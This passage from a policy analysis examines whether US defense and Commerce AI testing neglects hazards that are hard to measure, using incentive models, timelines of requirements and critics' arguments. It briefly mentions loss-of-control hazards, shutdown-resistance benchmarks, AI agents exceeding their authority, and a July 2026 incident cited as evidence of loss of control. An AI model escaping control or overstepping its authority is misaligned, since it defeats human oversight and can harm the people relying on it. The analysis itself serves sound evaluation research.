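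The worry about paperwork has a precedent. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors and officials had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. He still wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety.

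The three requirements for the supply-order agent could become less effective in the same way. An inspector might submit the same 50 drafts every quarter, and the auditor might start accepting a photograph of the tires. A reviewer can ask to see the last inspection that found a violation and ask what the staff changed as a result. If no inspection has ever found a violation, the reviewer can plant a false order and see whether anyone finds it.

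## Judging whether the testing approach caused the gaps

A hazard can be missing from a set of tests for reasons unrelated to testing. Blaming the testing approach means claiming that the same officials would have done more about loss of control, strategic misuse or systemic effects if they had relied less on scored tests. Nobody can observe what they would have done, but a reviewer can work out how scored tests might produce a gap and check whether the dates and the officials' stated reasons fit that explanation.

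### How a scored test can take time from an unscored one

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the best-known mechanism in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. For example, a teacher is supposed to raise test results and make children curious, but only the test results are easy to record.

In a simple version of the model, the employer pays a fixed salary β plus a bonus on each score:

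pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

The scores x₁ and x₂ depend on the worker's efforts t₁ and t₂, plus luck. Both tasks are equally tiring, so the worker's cost C depends only on total effort. The worker keeps adding effort to a task until the bonus for a little more of it equals the extra cost. To work on both tasks, the worker therefore needs

α₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) = α₂

If the second task has no score, α₂ is zero, and any bonus on the first task leads workers to put all their effort into it. An employer who needs the second task done should then pay no bonus. This assumes that workers on a plain salary will still do a fair amount of work and don't mind how they divide it.

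Test directors are unlikely to abandon a hazard entirely, because they usually care about it themselves and the first few days of testing find the most. Suppose a director has 100 test days for the supply-order agent, to divide between wrong quantities (hazard 1), which have an accuracy score, and diversion by an authorized user (hazard 10), which has no score. The director thinks the two matter equally. Four times as many days on a hazard find twice as many problems, so d days are worth √d. Superiors reward the accuracy score with weight r. The director then divides the days to maximize

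(1 + r)√a + √b, where a + b = 100

The best division has a/b = (1 + r)².

| Weight of the reward (r) | Days on wrong quantities | Days on diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 |

The effect disappears if nobody rewards the score, or if the buyer reserves 50 days for diversion and doesn't let the director reassign them. It shrinks if work on one hazard helps with the other, as when both tests use the same simulated ordering system. Giving diversion even a rough score also helps, if that score counts toward the reward. Holmström and Milgrom suggest assigning the easily scored work to one person and the rest to another. Congress did something similar in the 2026 defense act by separating the team that writes the test framework from the committee on advanced AI. In the model, splitting the work protects the unscored part only if the second person has time for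 it, but the committee has no staff of its own.

The model also assumes that the director would otherwise have spent the days on diversion. If a program spends ten days on diversion and ten on quantities, and a new accuracy requirement adds 80 days for quantities, diversion's share falls from 50 percent to 10 even though it still gets ten days. Some of the shift may also be sensible, because testing for a hazard that has no test method may find very little. The money might do more good if it paid for a second signature on large orders.

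Pentagon testers work under conditions much like those in the model. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its February 2025 guidebook that many programs lack the time, money or people for the larger tests AI needs. If nobody will pay for a measure of operators' situational awareness that goes beyond asking them, it advises testers to leave that measure out of the plan.

The guidebook also describes how a badly chosen reward can distort a product. In its hypothetical example, a contractor earns more for a chemical-weapons detector that rarely misses an attack. Training then penalizes misses heavily, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. The department calls this kind of mismatch a common failure. The buyer can fix it by scoring both misses and false alarms, since both are measurable, but there is no second score to add for diversion of supplies.

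The evidence doesn't include a record of how any defense program divided its test days before and after a scored requirement was introduced. Without one, the model shows that displacement could happen and roughly how large it might be, but not that it happened.

### Measurement as governance

A measure can also narrow people's idea of the risk, even when there is plenty of time for testing. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, argues that people who choose a measure are making a governance decision, usually without noticing. In her example, the designers of a hiring tool might estimate "employee quality" from past salary, averaged over three years. The tool would then rate women and minorities who were underpaid as worse employees, without anyone having decided that they were.

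Jacobs recommends two checks. Content validity depends on whether people agree on what the concept means and whether the measure captures all of it. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people start using the measure. For example, teachers teach to the test, and a company that calls a system "fair" under a narrow definition can make unequal results look acceptable. In the case of the armed drone, a commander who has seen "governable: passed" on a report may stop asking whether the crew can stop an attack under jamming, because "governable" has come to mean stopping within two seconds on a desert range.

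The choice of measure also affects who makes decisions. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) compares AI evaluations with technical standards, which experts in a field agree on and a recognized body publishes. Evaluations often lack both the agreement and the recognized body, and companies that sell AI design many of them. When officials treat evaluations as standards, authority moves from specialists in fields such as civil rights or consumer protection to specialists in AI. In the supply-order example, an AI engineer choosing a misuse benchmark would replace an auditor who has spent 20 years catching tire thieves.

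This argument explains how a hazard could be overlooked without anyone ranking it low. But the argument is hard to test because almost any choice of measure can be described afterward as a hidden decision, so a case with dates and consequences is more useful.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives an example from American policy on AI and weapons. Officials were worried about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. They could not easily measure how much a model contributed to any of these, but they could measure the computing power used to train it. President Biden's 2023 order therefore covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Export controls likewise set limits on chip performance. Gupta and Reddie argue that because nobody had defined the harm precisely, the proxy gradually became the objective.

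A rule based on training compute would miss two military uses of AI. Ukraine's forces run targeting models on modest hardware, with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. A dataset of Chinese origin is used to train software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

This is good evidence that a measurable stand-in for a harm can lead policymakers to target something other than the harm itself. It is weaker evidence that measurability was the only reason, because chips are also physical goods that inspectors can stop at a border. Gupta and Reddie add that a precise definition of the harm would have made the controls harder to reverse. That seems optimistic, because a new administration could have given the same reasons for reversing them however the harm was defined. Within four months of issuing its January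 2025 rules on the spread of AI, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy.

Measurability can bias attention toward catastrophic hazards as well as mundane ones. In this case, the convenient measure drew attention toward the largest models and the most catastrophic uses, and away from small targeting systems that armies already use.

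### Checking the dates

If the testing approach caused the gaps, the record should show that officials cited immature methods as a reason to limit the scope of tests, that hazards entered the requirements only after someone had found a way to measure them, and that hazards stayed there once they could be measured.

The first is true of the Pentagon's test manual, which excludes generative AI until procedures mature. But the manual excludes the whole technology, so it leaves out easy tests of generative AI's accuracy as well as hard tests for loss of control.

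The table below tests the second prediction. Deciding what counts as the "first usable measure" takes judgment, since researchers often argue about a measure for years. The requirements also vary in how binding they are, from a Pentagon manual to a European code that companies sign voluntarily.

| Hazard | First usable measure | Early AI-specific requirement | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
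| Wrong classifications | Accuracy, precision and recall, decades old | Pentagon test manual, December 2024 | Measure |
| Failure on tampered inputs | Success rates of attacks, mid-2010s | Pentagon test manual, December 2024 | Measure |
| Unfair treatment of groups | Error rates compared between groups, by 2016 | Pentagon ethical principles, February 2020 | Measure |
| Harmful manipulation | Controlled experiments, after March 2024 | EU code, July 2025 | Measure |
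| Loss of control over a general-purpose model | Benchmarks, mostly from 2025 | EU code, July 2025 | About the same time |
| Loss of effective control over a weapon | None agreed | Pentagon weapons directive, January 2023 or earlier | Requirement |
| Help with biological weapons | Randomized trial with beginners, summer 2025 | Biden's order, October 2023, through a compute threshold | Requirement |
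| Emergent behavior | None off the shelf as of February 2025 | Pentagon test manual, December 2024 | Requirement |
| Lack of "model objectivity" | None when Hegseth set the requirement | Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Requirement |

Four of the nine hazards had a requirement before they had a usable measure, which refutes the idea that officials wait for a measure before setting a requirement. Emergent behavior, meaning behavior that nobody could readily predict from the parts of a system, fits the claim that the testing approach caused the gaps especially poorly. The same Department of Defense manual that excludes generative AI requires operational testers to characterize emergent behavior in the systems it does cover. The department's guidebook notes that no ready-made measure exists, and it passes on the chief AI office's advice to pay for free-play exercises in which such behavior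 can appear, then follow up on whatever does.

In one case, the requirement went without detailed guidance for two years and eight months. In January 2023, the weapons directive required reviews meant to prevent loss of effective control, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) did not appear until September 2025.

Measurability seems to affect how officials write the requirement. The manual names three metrics that every test plan must include for wrong classifications, but it tells testers to "characterize" emergent behavior, which they could do with a paragraph or a month of exercises. A program manager who is short of time will find the second requirement much easier to satisfy with little work.

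A serious weakness of the table is that it can only include hazards covered by an existing requirement, while the causal claim is mostly about hazards without one. For example, many staffs could fail together because they share a model, and this hazard has neither an accepted test nor a clear place in the Pentagon's AI test rules. Its row would be blank in both columns, which is consistent with the causal claim but also with every rival explanation.

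The third prediction fits the evidence worst. The first counterexample is the compute threshold, which was about as measurable as a requirement can be. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that contained it. The second counterexample comes from the Pentagon's list of principles.

### The missing principle

The December 2024 manual requires operational testers to evaluate all five ethical principles. Two months later, the Department of Defense left "equitable" out of both lists of the principles in its guidebook for developmental testers, although one list refers readers to the 2021 memorandum that contains all five.

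The guidebook lists four principles but still contains traces of a fifth. It says that testers support "responsible" through their work on "the other four," but then describes only three. Its glossary calls avoiding unwanted bias one of the department's ethical principles, and its sections on data tell testers to look for bias against particular groups and refer them to tools for this.

These leftovers suggest that someone removed the word late and in a hurry. The guidebook gives no reason, so any explanation is an inference, but the most likely one is political. On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to abolish its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) offices, and the guidebook came out the next month. A year later, Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's AI strategy that DEI had no place in the department. An editing mistake is possible, but it would have had to happen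 in both lists.

Measurability is a poor explanation for why the department dropped fairness. If it had been cutting the principles that testers couldn't measure, it would have cut "responsible" first. Fairness has hundreds of published measures, whereas the department writes that metrics "are not well established" for the four principles it kept.

The omission may have changed little in practice. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that Pentagon manuals set requirements and guidebooks add detail. The guidebook therefore doesn't cancel the manual's five principles, and testers who follow it will still check their data for bias. The guidebook leaves out the name of this measured hazard but keeps many of its tests, which partly supports the third prediction. However, developmental testers who are short of time now have less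 reason to prioritize bias, and the planned second version of the guidebook could drop the tests too.

### "Demonstrable" risks

The clearest official language in favor of measurability comes from a civilian agency, the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The statement also requires the center to look into malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

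Read literally, this means a risk must be demonstrated before evaluators spend time on it. That is somewhat circular, because evaluators are often the ones who demonstrate risks. In June 2025, there was little evidence outside simulations that AI agents would exceed their authority in dangerous ways, partly because few people had looked. If a center with the staff and access to study a hazard avoids it for lack of evidence, the evidence will tend to come from an accident. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such an accident, and loss of control would now count as demonstrable on any ordinary reading of the word.

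But Lutnick's examples don't fit the measurability thesis well. Biological and chemical weapons are among the hardest risks to measure, and even the biology trial described earlier could not settle whether models help beginners. If ease of measurement had guided the list, model bias would have been near the top. "Demonstrable" risks may have meant something closer to risks that this administration takes seriously.

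Lutnick gave a political explanation, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," according to CIO Dive. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The words "such as" also leave the center free to study loss of control. The instruction is therefore evidence that officials found a standard of proof useful for setting priorities, but much weaker evidence that the standard came first and led to the priorities.

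### When speed gets the score

According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the Pentagon's AI strategy was one of three memoranda issued on January 9, 2026, three days before Hegseth presented the new approach in a speech. As earlier sections described, he ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment and asked for monthly figures on how fast projects deploy AI.

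In the memorandum, he also told commanders to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables," as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. According to the Department of War, he said in the speech that the department would now treat barriers in test and evaluation, among other areas, as "operational risks." A critic in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* concludes that the department now measures success by how quickly it adopts technology, and no longer by reliability or performance.

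Holmström and Milgrom's model applies here too, but with speed as the scored task and testing of every kind as the unscored one. Suppose pressure from the monthly figures leads the test director to finish in 60 days instead of 100, while r stays at 1. Days on wrong quantities fall from 80 to 48, and days on diversion from 20 to 12. Both hazards lose 40 percent of their testing days, so measuring a hazard well does not protect it from cuts when the pressure is to shorten the whole test program.

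Hegseth decided that speed was more important before he asked for a metric to enforce that decision, so the metric did not create the priority. Without it, he would still want the department to move fast. The metric may do further harm, though, because managers will pay attention to a number that goes to senior leaders every month.

### The opposite charge

Some critics of military AI think this account gets the priorities backward. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that policymakers have concentrated on the hypothetical use of AI to build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and for choosing targets, where errors kill civilians now. Commercial models can carry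 personal data from their training into these systems, and they give attackers new ways in. Khlaaf and her colleagues suggest that commercial models may need to be kept out of military systems altogether.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West extend the argument to testing. Engineers build nuclear plants and aircraft to risk limits that societies settled over decades. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have replaced these limits with looser ones of their own, and have justified the change by invoking existential risk and an arms race with China. They call this "safety revisionism" and say that words such as "alignment" have replaced terms with agreed meanings and consequences.

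A good deal of evidence supports their view. Gupta and Reddie reach a similar conclusion about compute thresholds from a different starting point. All four risks in the European code are potential catastrophes, as are Lutnick's main examples. Builders of benchmarks for AI agents have also favored shutdown resistance over robustness. The phrase "imperfect alignment" supports their point about vocabulary. The Pentagon's own safety standard requires a senior official to accept the high risk that comes with skipping a software analysis, but nobody has to accept the risk of imperfect alignment, because nothing defines how imperfect it is.

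The critics' charge fits the Pentagon's test offices much less well than it fits civilian policy, AI developers and political leaders. The offices' manual and guidebook are mostly about ordinary engineering: data quality, accuracy, robustness, operators' workload, and safety certification. Speculative catastrophe takes up little of the guidebook, so it doesn't seem to have displaced these subjects.

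It is also difficult to show that one concern took resources from the other. The reasoning follows the multitask model, with catastrophe as the favored task, and again there is no evidence that engineers, days or money moved. Public concern about catastrophe may instead have brought in money that nobody would have spent on targeting software. Some of the catastrophes have also become less speculative since Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, as the Zero Energy results show.

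Even so, the critics' evidence seriously weakens the case for measurability bias as a general law. If they are right, hazards with poor measures attracted the most attention, and hazards that engineers have known how to assess for decades attracted too little. Their remedy would also keep language models out of most weapons if buyers applied aviation's failure-rate limits strictly, because the trial counts calculated earlier show that no feasible amount of testing could establish those rates for a language model.

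### Telling the causes apart

A reviewer who sees only the test schedule can't tell a biased director from one who honestly thinks diversion is a smaller problem. In the example above, a reward for the accuracy score with r = 1 produced a split of 80 days to 20. A director who has no reward but believes that diversion matters half as much as wrong quantities would maximize √a + ½√b, and the best split is again 80 to 20.

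The causes do differ in what they predict when something changes.

| Possible cause | What the records should show | Case that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | A hazard gets more attention once it has a measure, without new evidence of harm | New York's hiring audits, which left out disability |
| Politics | Hazards enter or leave after a change of leadership, whatever their metrics | "Equitable" and "model objectivity" |
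| Speed | All testing shrinks by about the same proportion | The January 2026 strategy |
| Institutional remit | Another office has the hazard among its written duties | Accountability for strikes |
| Doubt about likelihood | Attention rises when evidence of harm appears | Possibly loss of control before July 2026 |

A gap in testing can have more than one cause, and one cause can hide another. A leader who wants speed may leave out a test and say that the methods are not mature, because that reason sounds more respectable. An official who doubts that AI could escape human control may do so because nobody has measured that risk. This makes disagreement about likelihood the hardest alternative explanation to separate from measurability. A new test usually produces new evidence of harm, as the AI Security Institute's tests of agents on the live internet did, so officials who then pay more attention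 may be responding to the existence of the test or to its alarming result.

The reasons people gave at the time are the best evidence available, and they differ from case to case. In New York, advocates were told that disability discrimination was too hard to measure. The Pentagon manual gives a similar reason for leaving out generative AI. Hegseth gave speed as his reason, and Lutnick gave politics. Officials don't always state their real reasons, but in the first two cases they had little to gain by inventing a technical difficulty, because admitting one makes their own rules look incomplete.

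A better test would be an experiment. Researchers could recruit 200 program managers and testers, give them all the same description of two hazards, and ask each person to divide 100 test days between them. A random half would also read that the second hazard has an accepted benchmark. If the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 15 days, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a six-day difference between the group averages. The researchers could ask afterward how likely and how serious each person thought the second hazard was. If the groups' estimates matched but their division of days differed, the benchmark itself would have caused the difference. Some of that difference could still be sensible, because a day of testing finds more problems with a good method. To separate this sensible response from bias, the researchers could tell a third group that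 the second hazard has no benchmark but that a day of expert review finds just as many problems as a day of benchmark testing would.
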